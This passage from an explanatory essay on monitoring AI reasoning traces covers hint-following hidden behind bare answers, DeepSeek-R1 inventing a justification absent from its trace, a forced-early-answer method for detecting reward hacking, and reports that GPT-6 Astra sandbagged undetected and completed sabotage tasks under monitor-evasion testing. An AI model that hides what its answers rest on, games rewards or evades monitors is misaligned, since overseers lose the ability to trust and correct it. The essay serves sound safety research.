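Short outputs account for much of the 55.4%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 outputs mentioned a hint, and many were just an option letter. On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly reached A in its trace, then cited the answer key's C and switched to it. Its output was just "C", so a monitor reading the trace could see the reason for the switch, but a user reading only the output could not.

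In another, more worrying case, DeepSeek-R1 followed a hint to a wrong answer about diabetic patients, then justified it in the output with a physiological mechanism that appeared nowhere in its trace.

The keyword counts could be too low or too high. Young notes that they miss paraphrases, but the keywords also include common words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which a trace of several thousand tokens may contain for other reasons. A trace can also repeat a hint without relying on it. Some of the 1,236 cases may involve no hidden influence, because the model might have chosen the same wrong option without a hint.

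The measured rate of disclosure depends heavily on how researchers define it. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The article also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that did not name the hint counted as faithful on other measures.

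### Early forced answers as a test for cheating

Undisclosed influences are hard to find by reading the trace, so *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) looks for them by cutting the reasoning off early and forcing an answer. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. Its premise is that cheating usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a cheating model should be able to earn the reward from only the first part of its reasoning.

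They force answers at several cuts in each trace. For mathematics problems they sample five at each cut and average the rewards. If x is the share of the trace the model has seen and R(x) is the average reward at that point, the score is the area under the curve:

score = ∫₀¹ R(x) dx

A model that earns the full reward from the 10% cut onwards scores about 0.9, while one that earns it only in the last tenth scores about 0.1. The method flags a response if its score exceeds the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

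Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models on tasks with deliberate flaws. In the math tasks, either the question contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, or the scoring software accepted any negative number. In the coding tasks, either the prompt contained a solution, or the software accepted any program containing the word "else". To identify real cheating, they either replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed, or rescored the response using software without the flaw.

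They compared the method with reader models that judged whether the full trace showed signs of exploitation. The readers were Qwen 2.5 models with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code. The measure was F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged responses that are cheating) with recall R (the share of cheating responses that the method flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

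For a cheating model with 3 billion parameters and hints in the question, the results were:

| Task | Early forced answers | Reader model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Near 1.0 | Near 0.7 |
| Code | 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

The reader model for mathematics relied mostly on logical errors in the trace, which are poor evidence of cheating because honest traces contain them too. Detection based on early forced answers also reached an F1 above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the training problems contained a hint.

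In one geometry problem, forced answers matched the hint early on, while the trace worked towards a different, incorrect result and switched to the hinted answer at the end. If the trace stated that incorrect result as an answer to the whole question, this is a conflict case with a known cause, because the researchers planted the hint.

The score measures how early a model can earn the reward, which isn't always the same as how little work it does. When the software accepted any negative number, the model kept its reasoning intact and added a minus sign to the result. A rough guess with a minus sign would earn the reward wherever the reasoning was cut off.

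Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits problems that need reasoning. On an easy question, an honest model can also answer from a short prefix, so many of R1's ordinary traces on MMLU-Redux would probably look like cheating. Wang and colleagues also expect penalising high scores during training to teach models to cheat in ways that only work with the full trace, but they didn't test this.

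Live monitoring is also difficult because the method needs a reward, and a user's question doesn't come with scoring software. The method seems better suited to checking a training set. A language model identified the disguised problem number as the flaw when the team showed it responses grouped by score, but not when the groups were based on the reader model's labels.

### How many alarms would be real

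Cheating was common in those tests but may be rare in ordinary use, which would change how likely an alarm is to be correct. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 traces, 10 hide the real basis for their answer. A gap appears in 80% of those 10 and in 5% of the rest.

| | Traces | With a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Real basis hidden | 10 | 8 |
| Nothing hidden | 9,990 | About 500 |
| All | 10,000 | About 508 |

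Only 8 of the 508 alarms (1.6%) are real, and the detector misses two hidden cases. Its F1 is 0.03 here, but would be 0.86 on a test set with equal numbers of hidden and other cases.

Even the 5% may be optimistic. For 41% of R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. A detector that flagged every such trace would raise about 4,100 false alarms per 10,000 traces, and roughly one alarm in 500 would be real.

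A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept 7 of the 8 real ones, 57 alarms would remain, of which 12% would be real. Trying another suffix could clear extraction errors, but if a question is easy for the model, it will usually give the same answer under any suffix. To clear those alarms, a monitor would have to check what the trace discloses or change the suspected influence.

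A 1.6% success rate can still be useful, since reading 508 traces to find eight hidden cases takes much less work than reading all 10,000 to find ten. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about monitors with many false positives, which can still flag suspicious actions when having the model try again takes few resources.

### When the reasoning has to appear in the trace

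Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from AI companies, research institutes and universities, consider trace monitoring a valuable but fragile addition to other safety measures. They begin their case by distinguishing models that have to write out their reasoning from models that only tend to.

The "must" comes from the transformer architecture, which nearly all leading models use. While a transformer processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which acts as working memory. The paper adds that people can usually understand this text because models learn ordinary language before they learn to reason.

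Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made a related argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). In Wang and colleagues' summary, even unfaithful traces are partly informative when success requires reasoning. One of Wang and colleagues' own experiments supports this. When they replaced a hint of 12 with 3×3+3, the model had to write out the calculation to use the hint, and their largest reader model got better at detecting the cheating.

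What a silence case means depends on how hard the question is. On an easy recall question, an early forced answer shows that the model didn't need the trace, so what it writes there depends on habit. On harder questions, where Boppana's readings improved along with the text, a monitor has more reason to expect the trace to contain reasoning the model needs.

Korbak and colleagues warn that even when a task requires a reasoning trace, a model might write only the harmless part of its reasoning, and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning at all. When a task doesn't require a trace, they don't regard a harmless-looking one as strong evidence of safety.

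Developers can influence how much a model has to write. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model at higher reasoning effort can match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, but this uses more computing power. Asking the model follow-up questions and reading the new traces also helped.

Monitoring reasoning traces is fragile because it depends on how models are trained and designed. Rewarding traces for how they look could make them reflect the model's reasoning less accurately, and rewarding the final output could indirectly do the same. More reinforcement learning could make traces less readable, and new architectures could let models reason for longer without writing their reasoning down.

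Two of these risks have since come up in practice. OpenAI found that automated graders had seen traces during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from Redwood Research, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had damaged monitorability. The other risk is architectural. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. The experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

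### What activation readings could add

Boppana and colleagues recommend monitoring activations to cover cases where the text lags behind them. This would help most on easy questions, where the necessity argument is weakest. Korbak and colleagues also want several layers of monitoring, preferably ones that fail in different situations.

But a head trained to predict answers would be little help with Young's 1,236 cases with no mention of the hint. It might predict option C early without showing that C came from an answer key. A more useful head would detect reliance on the key, and its training labels would have to come from runs in which researchers added, removed or changed the key.

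A sudden change in a probe's reading is also a poor guide to the text around it. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, written reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large probe shift as in windows without one. This pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS-120B the written reconsideration tended to come before the probe shift. A shift with no written reconsideration nearby is therefore poor evidence of concealment.

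### How far OpenAI relied on traces in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* listed trace monitoring as one layer of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review. The limitation in the title is reassuring because a model that can't control its trace can't easily remove evidence from it.

That limitation had weakened by September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model controls its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

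The same document describes alignment as the primary protection and monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI still monitors Astra's full internal runs, including traces, and checks all of its tool use in external deployment for misaligned behaviour. It concludes that auditing needs methods beyond reading the trace.

According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the decline is in how much incriminating information the trace contains. Like Young's measure, this is a measure of disclosure, not of when the trace states an answer, so these findings don't show that answer gaps have become more common.

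In a later OpenAI study more closely related to answer gaps, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, its structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They measured how well models perform without a trace and how well they control their traces. Better base models and some architectural changes improved performance without a trace, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase control. They call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces. If models do improve without a trace, forced answers given before any reasoning should be correct more often on harder questions, and silence cases should become more common too.

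Outside testers see a similar trend. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in its pre-deployment tests.

More text doesn't always help a monitor, either. Exame reports a simulation by the institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. The monitor missed 19% of the records containing violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full traces. Plausible explanations in the traces may have led the monitor to overlook violations, but OpenAI's system card gives neither the cause nor the number of records.

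### Who can take each reading

| Reading or test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stated answer | The raw trace |
| Forced answer | The raw trace, and a way to make the model continue from supplied text |
| Free continuation | The same, with several samples from each prefix |
| Edited stated answer | The same, with permission to alter the trace |
| Confidence in a forced answer | Token probabilities as well |
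| Trained head or logit lens | The model's weights, or activations from whoever runs it |

Wang and Zhu describe free continuation as a black-box method because it needs only sampling access. The service must also accept an unfinished trace and let the model continue it as its own reasoning. A summary of the trace doesn't work, because part of a summary isn't a prefix of the trace the model wrote.

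Anyone with enough hardware can take all of these readings from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. R1 is so large that most people can't run it, let alone store its activations. The developer of a closed model has full access and decides what others receive. Young left out proprietary models because they expose their reasoning in different ways and with varying amounts of processing.

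OpenAI publishes monitorability results in its system cards and has released datasets and code for many of its tests. Outsiders can use the released material on models they can run, but they need OpenAI's cooperation to examine raw traces from its closed models, and that access can come with conditions. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI models to process OpenAI's raw traces. The institute said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models from the same family may share blind spots.
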